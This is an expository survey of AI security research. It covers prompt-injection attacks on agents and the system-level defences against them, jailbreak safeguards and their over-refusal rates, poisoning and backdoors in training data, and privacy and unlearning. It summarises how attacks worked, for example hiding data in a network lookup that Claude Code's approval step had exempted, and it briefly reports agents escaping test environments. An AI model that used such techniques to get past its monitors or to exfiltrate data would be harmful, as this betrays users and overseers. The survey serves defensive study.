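*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, makes the general argument for this approach. An operating system doesn't trust the programs it runs, and the researchers want the software around an agent to treat its model the same way. They accept that training can make successful attacks much rarer, but they argue that permission to act shouldn't depend on how a model interprets a sentence. They also conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past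 models trained to separate instructions from data. The record so far fits that conjecture but doesn't prove it.

Their evidence is eleven attacks on real products, which they compare with established security principles. These principles are least privilege, secure information flow, complete mediation, tamper resistance, and designing for human error. Complete mediation means the monitor checks every request, and tamper resistance means attackers can't alter the parts of the system that enforce the rules. An example of human error is a user approving a request without understanding it.

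The researchers judge that all eleven attacks violated secure information flow. The table shows which other principles each one violated.

| Target or name of attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message made the assistant hide private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | A web page made the coding agent put its files online | Least privilege |
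| Devin (secrets) | The agent leaked secrets | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | A code file made the agent send out private keys | Least privilege |
| Cursor | A project ticket made the agent leak login details | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page made an agent paste and run a command | Least privilege, human error |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document planted a lasting instruction to leak conversations | Tamper resistance |
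| Amp | An attacker could run commands through the coding agent | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to the theft of a user's login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained codes that controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A prompt injection misled a browsing agent | Human error |

The attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how a monitor can fail. The agent required approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted a command that tests network connections. The test starts by looking up an internet address, and the attacker could hide private data in that lookup.

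The eleven cases show that old principles describe the new failures well, but they are weaker evidence that a useful product could have followed those principles. The researchers concede that their suggested defences against the Copilot attack would be incomplete, partly because nobody can list every safe web address. Sorting the cases by principle also takes judgement. The researchers say in their discussion that the attack on ChatGPT's memory violated least privilege, but they leave this out of their table.

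Confinement can fail in practice too, as it did in 2026 when OpenAI's own agents escaped from isolated test environments.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) also favour system-level defences in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, but they doubt that fixed plans and rules are enough for a general-purpose agent. Suppose an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, and the service has moved. An agent that has to follow its original plan will keep trying the old address instead of looking up the new one. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each test result determines which file the agent needs to open next. A planner could include some alternatives, but it can't foresee every error, and an attacker may be able to influence which alternative the agent takes.

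Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, so CaMeL's score of 77% is weak evidence of how it would do on more open-ended work.

They also criticise the policy that CaMeL used for payments in AgentDojo, which requires the recipient's details to come from the user. This rule blocks a legitimate payment if the employee asks the assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the account number is in the bill. The rule is too loose if she asks the assistant to pay Joe back for some flowers and it looks up the price online, because a planted instruction can raise the amount. The CaMeLoT rule quoted earlier would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any bill if it had to read the amount from the bill itself. A rule that suits every payment is difficult to write, and ordinary users would have to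 write or approve many such rules. CaMeL's inventors acknowledge this burden and warn that people who receive too many approval requests may start accepting them all.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that some security decisions still need a language model, because ordinary code can't judge whether a new web address fits the user's purpose. They would give that model only a short, structured description of the proposed change, without the web page that prompted it, and ask it only whether the change is justified. An attacker might still influence the description, for instance by choosing a convincing web address, but would have far less room to do so than in a page of free text. Xiang and colleagues accept that this gives up a complete guarantee, and aim instead to block simple attacks and make serious ones harder to carry out.

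By that standard, they find that Progent relies too much on the model, which updates Progent's rules after reading unrestricted text from outside. The solver that Shi and colleagues describe addresses part of this criticism, because a fooled model can no longer add a permission unnoticed. But somebody still has to approve the addition, and the check is useless if the user approves everything. Software that refuses every addition would keep the agent from finishing the tasks in Alice's email.

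*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is stricter about using models for these decisions. It calls for software that translates a user's request into formal rules and verifies that the rules match the request. It lists this as an open problem because ordinary language is ambiguous and any program that checks the match will sometimes be wrong. Xiang and colleagues add that even a perfect model couldn't know which emails a particular user considers "urgent" without asking.

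### Have attackers adapted to these defences?

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their adaptive tests, so the results that discredited many filters are not evidence for or against these designs. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported a small adaptive test of Progent. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with published weights, and they used eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo. To try to fool the model that writes Progent's rules, they wrote an attack template that presented the attacker's action as a routine step with prior approval.

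| Part of AgentDojo | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average attack success rate to about a sixth of its undefended level, and the adaptive attack did no better than the static one. Three runs gave similar results. The office tasks can't show whether Progent helps, because no injection succeeded there even without a defence. Excluding those tasks, the average success rate is about 39% without a defence, 6% with Progent under the static attack, and 4% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

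An adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is probably a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording aimed at the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one handwritten template, whereas Nasr and colleagues ran searches of up to 800 attempts per case. Progent's developers had earlier attacked the rule-writing model, with GPT-4o, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools of this kind, say their result doesn't establish that such defences are harder to beat.

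In this test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A stronger model might write better rules and so reduce the drop in completed tasks.

Ma and colleagues ran a broader test, in which a language model rewrote each injection over six rounds. Against an agent using GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, 28.0% with the PIGuard filter and 7.7% with Progent. Rewriting the injections raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, a system-level defence that uses a language model for some of its checks. According to Ma and colleagues, rewording an injection can't defeat defences that track information flow, such as CaMeL and their own system, ROPE, as long as the policies are correct.

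But their attacker could do little more than reword its injections. It didn't know which defence it faced, and learned only whether each injection had worked. An attacker who knew the policy could look for ways to do harm using only permitted actions, such as making a larger payment to an approved recipient. Narisetty and colleagues say they will test this kind of attack next.

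## How well do safeguards stop users from obtaining harmful content?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent limit what an agent can do, which protects its user from attacks by third parties. These limits don't help when the user is the attacker and wants, for example, instructions for making a chemical weapon, because the answer itself is harmful and a model can write it without tools.

Most defences against prompt injection also rely on distinguishing the user's words from text written by someone else. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and writes the whole message, so that distinction doesn't help. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested several injection defences against jailbreaks of two small models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate was 34% with no defence and 34% to 38% with three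 of the injection defences. The same three helped somewhat on Llama-3.1-8B.

Safeguards against harmful content have to judge what an answer contains, not who wrote the instruction, as with prompt injection, and it is hard to draw the line between allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited and fixing a known bug is benign. Searching a program for unknown flaws falls in between, because the program's owner and a criminal might ask for it in the same words. For its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic aims to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, so the line moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

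### The layers in use

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that check the question, the answer or both. They also watch for accounts that keep making suspicious requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the filters to block it and add it to the tests for later models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study and respond to jailbreaks.

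### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a ten-step process, he would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because he could look elsewhere for the missing steps.

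Training the filters starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples and add known styles of jailbreak, and a model invents further attacks. Anthropic then trains two filters on these examples, mixed with ordinary harmless text so that the filters learn what not to block. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data.

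One filter checks the user's message, and a second checks the answer as the model generates it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second filter estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausibly between roughly 3,200 and 7,400). Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Most of the best reports relied on flaws in the automatic grading rather than in the filters. One apparent success came from a software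 fault that let the model keep writing briefly after a filter had flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computing and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, on kinds of jailbreak it had not been trained on. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

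These well-known figures come from two systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the impractical prototype. Researchers tested the practical version against a fixed set of attacks, a method that has given misleading results before. A practical version that covered the prototype's full list of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### The 2026 version

Further testing broke the original design. Its output filter checked the answer without the question, and an answer can look harmless alone but harmful beside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of filters with an "exchange" filter that checks both together. This was more secure but took 50% more compute, so they looked for a way to screen most of the traffic with less.

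Their answer was a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway as it writes. The probe gives every position in an answer a score, averaged over 16 pieces of text during training. Training it is awkward because each example has only one label, and a conversation labelled harmful usually begins harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty at each position *t* by a weight that depends on the score *z*ₜ:

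*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, the later passage counts about 400 times (e⁶) as much. Giving the opening a low score then adds almost nothing to the probe's penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on any passage that the probe wrongly scores as harmful, which discourages false alarms.

In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. The system then combines their scores for that traffic, weighting the probe 0.55 and the filter 0.45. The table compares this system with its predecessors. A high-risk break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

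| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk breaks | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Computing use is more than 40 times lower than with the exchange filter, but the gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about four breaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

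Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the oldest system were universal, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Testers found one universal jailbreak of the exchange filter, after 100 hours. They found none for the third system, but experts outside the paid programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers also found none for the newest system, which was attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours.

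### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading developers' models by attacking them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

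The two times aren't quite comparable, because the 10 minutes covered finding and applying an attack that was already public, while the seven hours included inventing a new one. But the later model withstood the public attacks, which any criminal would try first.

The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of its team, Davies (2025) reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Among the latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the developer. Davies credits progress in safeguards to the money and effort spent on them, not to more capable models.

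In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before launch. According to the security website Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those jailbreaks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

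Fable 5 may be an exception. Several groups, including the institute, spent a total of thousands of hours attacking it before its launch in June 2026, and Anthropic reported that none had found a universal jailbreak.

### A dispute over what counts as a break

Three days after that launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) presents the episode as a plain failure, since Anthropic had promised that the model's guardrails would prevent its use in cyberattacks.

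Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous. Every other model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and it considers this jailbreak to fall within that margin. The government lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the jailbreak more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

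Both accounts can be true, because they define success differently. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4, based on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that revealed the famous Log4Shell flaw would have scored high in 2021, when nobody knew of the flaw, but would score 0 today. The scale is more informative than a count of jailbreaks, but it depends on judgement, and Anthropic has an interest in how people grade attacks on its own models.

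By September 2026, Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak of the next version, Fable 5.1. Critical is the top level of the draft scale, so this doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks. Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but its filters are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with prompt injection, developers' own scores don't show whose models are safer. Outside tests, such as *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), help a little. That study used automated attacks to try to make the models comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search succeeded against Opus 4.8 about 11% of the time.

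### Layers on small open models

Companies that run small open models themselves often can't afford to train filters like Anthropic's. Bayoumi and colleagues tested safeguards that need no training. Their layered defence puts Spotlighting's markers around the user's message, adds a safety reminder, and then has the model check its own answer before releasing it. They ran a fixed set of 300 attacks, then let a small attacking model make up to ten attempts at each harmful request. The table shows the attack success rates.

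| Defence | Qwen, fixed attacks | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed attacks | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Retrying raised the attacker's success rate by 8 to 40 percentage points, with the largest rise on Qwen without a defence. On Llama, there was no clear difference between the reminder and Spotlighting against fixed attacks, but the reminder was far more effective against repeated attempts. Most of the rise on Qwen came from making more attempts rather than from learning from the replies. In a sample of 100 requests, the attacker beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't.

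The layered defence also raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the models refused, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. An earlier design was meant to avoid these refusals by defending only the requests that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's newest system carries a similar risk, because harmful content that the probe misses never reaches the larger filter.

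### Is the attacker's cost a good measure?

Since testers keep finding jailbreaks, developers increasingly aim to make them harder to produce. Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance isn't possible today, and wants universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be "very expensive to produce". This is a reasonable goal because many people will give up after an hour, and a long series of failed attempts gives the developer time to notice the account and close it.

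The nonprofit FAR.AI has tried to measure how much it costs to find jailbreaks that work on many harmful requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields. Finding a universal combination cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way, if it exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

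The price depends heavily on the attacker. When one experienced tester chose 500 combinations, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini, about 12 and 26 times the rates for random combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out adaptive attacks, which they expect to do better against the strongest models. The UK institute's experts broke GPT-5.6 within hours before its launch. OpenAI had fixed those vulnerabilities before FAR.AI's test, but the institute's results suggest that a skilled team may need to spend far less than $14,000.

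Expert hours have the same weakness, and Davies calls them "a pretty rough metric". They leave out the years the experts spent building their skills and tools, so a beginner would need much longer. They also don't account for sharing. If one person spends 100 hours on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the institute's universal jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded model, so neither attackers nor defenders can assume that a jailbreak will reduce accuracy.

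The cost will probably fall as attacking models improve, as it did in Google DeepMind's tests of prompt injection. Davies says his team has found more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. A price measured in July may therefore be out of date by December, even if the developer hasn't changed the model.

Making one model harder to break also does little if a similar model is easy to break. A user whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 instead, and loses only the difference in ability between the two. The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worth having because they delay when dangerous abilities become easily and widely available. Governments and companies can use that time to prepare.

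## Are attacks on training data, private data and open weights better understood?

The attacks described so far reach a finished model through its inputs. An attacker can also tamper with the data before training, search a model for private text it has memorised, or download the weights and change them. Researchers understand some of these problems much better than others. They have an agreed definition and a proof for private training data, but they still disagree about how to run a fair test for open weights.

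### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison training data without access to the developer's systems. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that success depends instead on the number of poisoned documents. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

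They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The poison was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

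For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

These results are limited in scope. Gibberish does little harm and models easily learn to produce it, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

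An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up there. They simulated the comments on saved pages so as not to harm real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, the software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality:

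0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which could be done with a program that posts comments automatically. The rate may be too high, because a saved page doesn't show whether the site blocks such programs. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural prose.

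### From gibberish to harmful actions

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a dangerous backdoor can survive the later stages of training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated as fact that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command, which would download and run the attacker's program.

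The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests that contained such a path. When the training documents acted out the attack as a conversation, the rate was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a habit more easily than a belief. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal quality check would not reveal the backdoor.

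This attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. They made up 0.1% of the training text. Hu and colleagues tried smaller amounts only with a weaker trigger, a rare string of symbols. In a single training run with that trigger, 500,000 documents gave a success rate of 20.0%, and 2,500 documents gave 1.4%. The number of documents an attacker needs therefore seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the trigger.

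Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' main test, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one brand over another. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and their two largest kept less than 15%. Both results could be right, since a fixed command and a mild preference are very different things to learn. Settling the question for leading commercial models would require training them from scratch with and without poisoned data, and Rando and colleagues point out that one such run can cost millions of dollars.

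### Finding a backdoor

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Inspection helps the defender only if it can detect the poisoning.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on memorisation. When given only the special markers that normally open a conversation, a backdoored model often repeats fragments of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and looks for ones that make the model's output unusually predictable and draw its attention away from the rest of the prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no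 false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied responses. It may also be less effective when the trigger is a topic or writing style instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor connected with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor.

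Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 backdoored models for testing methods of finding backdoors. Their defender has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. The simplest method was the most successful. It tried about 24,000 pieces of words and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, which a real defender could not do. Gradient searches never found the trigger and turned up ordinary jailbreaks instead. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

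Detectors can also fail against attackers who adapt to them, as the filters for prompt injection did. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew which part of the weights it examined.

Image generators can have backdoors too. People often customise these models with small add-on files that teach a new style or character, and a poisoned add-on can make the model draw a picture the attacker chose whenever a prompt contains a certain word. *TokenScanner* (2026) checks an add-on against every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It caught 96.55% of poisoned add-ons but also flagged 10.95% of clean ones. If one add-on in 100 were poisoned, scanning 10,000 would produce about 97 correct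 alarms and 1,084 false ones.

Another approach is to scan the prompts. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested this on models that produce both text and images. One scanner caught 70% of triggers made with look-alike letters, but the scanners missed almost all triggers made of ordinary words.

Since detection is unreliable, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, as a reference monitor does. Such checks wouldn't help with a chatbot that had learned to prefer one brand, because no single answer would break a rule.

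Of the five tests of maturity, research on poisoning best meets the one on setting bounds on the attacker, because different studies can use the number of planted documents as a natural limit. It partly meets the test of reproducibility, since Hughes and colleagues have released their models and Hu and colleagues have released their code. Success is easy to define when the attacker wants gibberish or a fixed command, but not when the goal is subtler behaviour, such as slipping flaws into code. The field has no standard attack that a detector must withstand, and no detector is backed by a proof or a long track record.

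### Private text in the weights

Models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long passages of published books from four commercial models. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, produced the text without a jailbreak. Extraction tests undercount what a model has memorised, because a passage may come out only after the right prompt. They also can't show where the model got the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that a passage may come from a website that quoted the book.

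Membership inference attacks only try to find out whether a particular text was in the training data. Even that can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model on the records of cancer patients, knowing that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. The attack relies on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on.

Researchers score each of these attacks by the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested a powerful attack that trains many comparison models, and the attack scored below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

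Some earlier results looked better because the test was faulty. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers often collected the texts from outside the training data after the model's release, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer writing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by using a saved copy of a partly trained model to compare texts it had already seen with texts from the same dataset that it had not yet seen. On models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, no attack scored significantly better than guessing.

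These are average results for ordinary text, so they don't show that any particular secret is safe. The books show that models memorise some passages very well.

### A guarantee against every attack

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good today's attacks are. It requires that adding or removing one record should barely change what training produces. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* a training procedure that involves some randomness, and *S* any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

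P[ *M*(*D*) ∈ *S* ] ≤ exp(*ε*) · P[ *M*(*D*′) ∈ *S* ] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit. If *ε* is 2, exp(2) is about 7.4, so no result can be more than about 7.4 times as likely with a record as without it, apart from *δ*. A membership inference attack that wrongly flags only 1% of the records outside the training data can therefore correctly flag at most about 7.4% of the records in it. An attacker who initially thought a record had an even chance of being included could become at most about 88% sure from the model. These limits apply even if the attacker has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset.

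The usual way to get this guarantee is to change how training uses gradients. Private training takes the gradient *gᵢ* of each training example, shortens it if it is longer than a fixed limit *C*, adds up the results and then adds random noise in proportion to *C*:

Σᵢ clip(*gᵢ*, *C*) + noise

The limit restricts how much any one example can affect the weights, and the noise hides the remaining effect. Very large batches help because they make the noise smaller relative to what the examples have in common.

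Google used this method to train a language model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, in batches of about 518,000 pieces of text. Its report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2.0 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google showed the model the openings of about a million passages from its training data, and it never continued one with the original text, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models, which Google trained without differential privacy, sometimes did.

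The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person, so somebody whose phone number appears in many sequences has less protection. Google also used some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. By the standard rule for repeated records, seven copies raise *ε* from 2 to 14. The guarantee then offers practically no protection, since exp(14) is about 1.2 million. Most documents, however, appeared fewer than three times.

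VaultGemma is also much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. The table compares it with Google's Gemma 3 and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

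Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found it less factual than Gemma 3. When writing about science, VaultGemma had an average factual accuracy score of 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. Gemma 3 differs from VaultGemma in other ways, so private training may not account for the whole gap.

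A company can save money by applying differential privacy only when it fine-tunes an existing model on its own data. This protects the company's data but not the text the original developer trained the model on. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

Differential privacy is the closest thing in AI security to a mature science. Researchers agree on the definition, and the guarantee is proven to hold even against an extremely powerful attacker. The lack of a strong standard attack matters less here than elsewhere because the proof covers every attack, though attacks are still useful for catching programming mistakes. The weak point is practical use, because a company that adopted the model and method Google has published would give up about five years of progress. The proof also covers only training data, so it wouldn't stop the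 email assistant from leaking a message it just read.

### Making a model forget

Suppose a customer asks a company to delete her data after the company has trained a model on it. The company could retrain the model from scratch without the data, but this is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods that edit the finished model instead. Developers also hope to use these methods to remove copyrighted books and dangerous knowledge.

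Unlearning originally had a precise goal, which was to make the edited model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a given training record. Rando and colleagues explain that this goal stopped being enough when developers began trying to remove whole subjects, such as biological weapons or the Harry Potter books. Knowledge of a subject comes from many documents, and much of what a weapon-maker needs to know is also ordinary virology. Researchers rarely have a model trained without the subject for comparison. Even if a model no longer answers questions about a subject, the knowledge may still be in its weights.

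*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. A little further training on related but harmless text can bring that knowledge back. *KUDA* (2026) points out that storing the weights at lower numerical precision, a routine way to save memory, can also restore it. This is probably because unlearning makes small changes to the weights, which rounding can undo.

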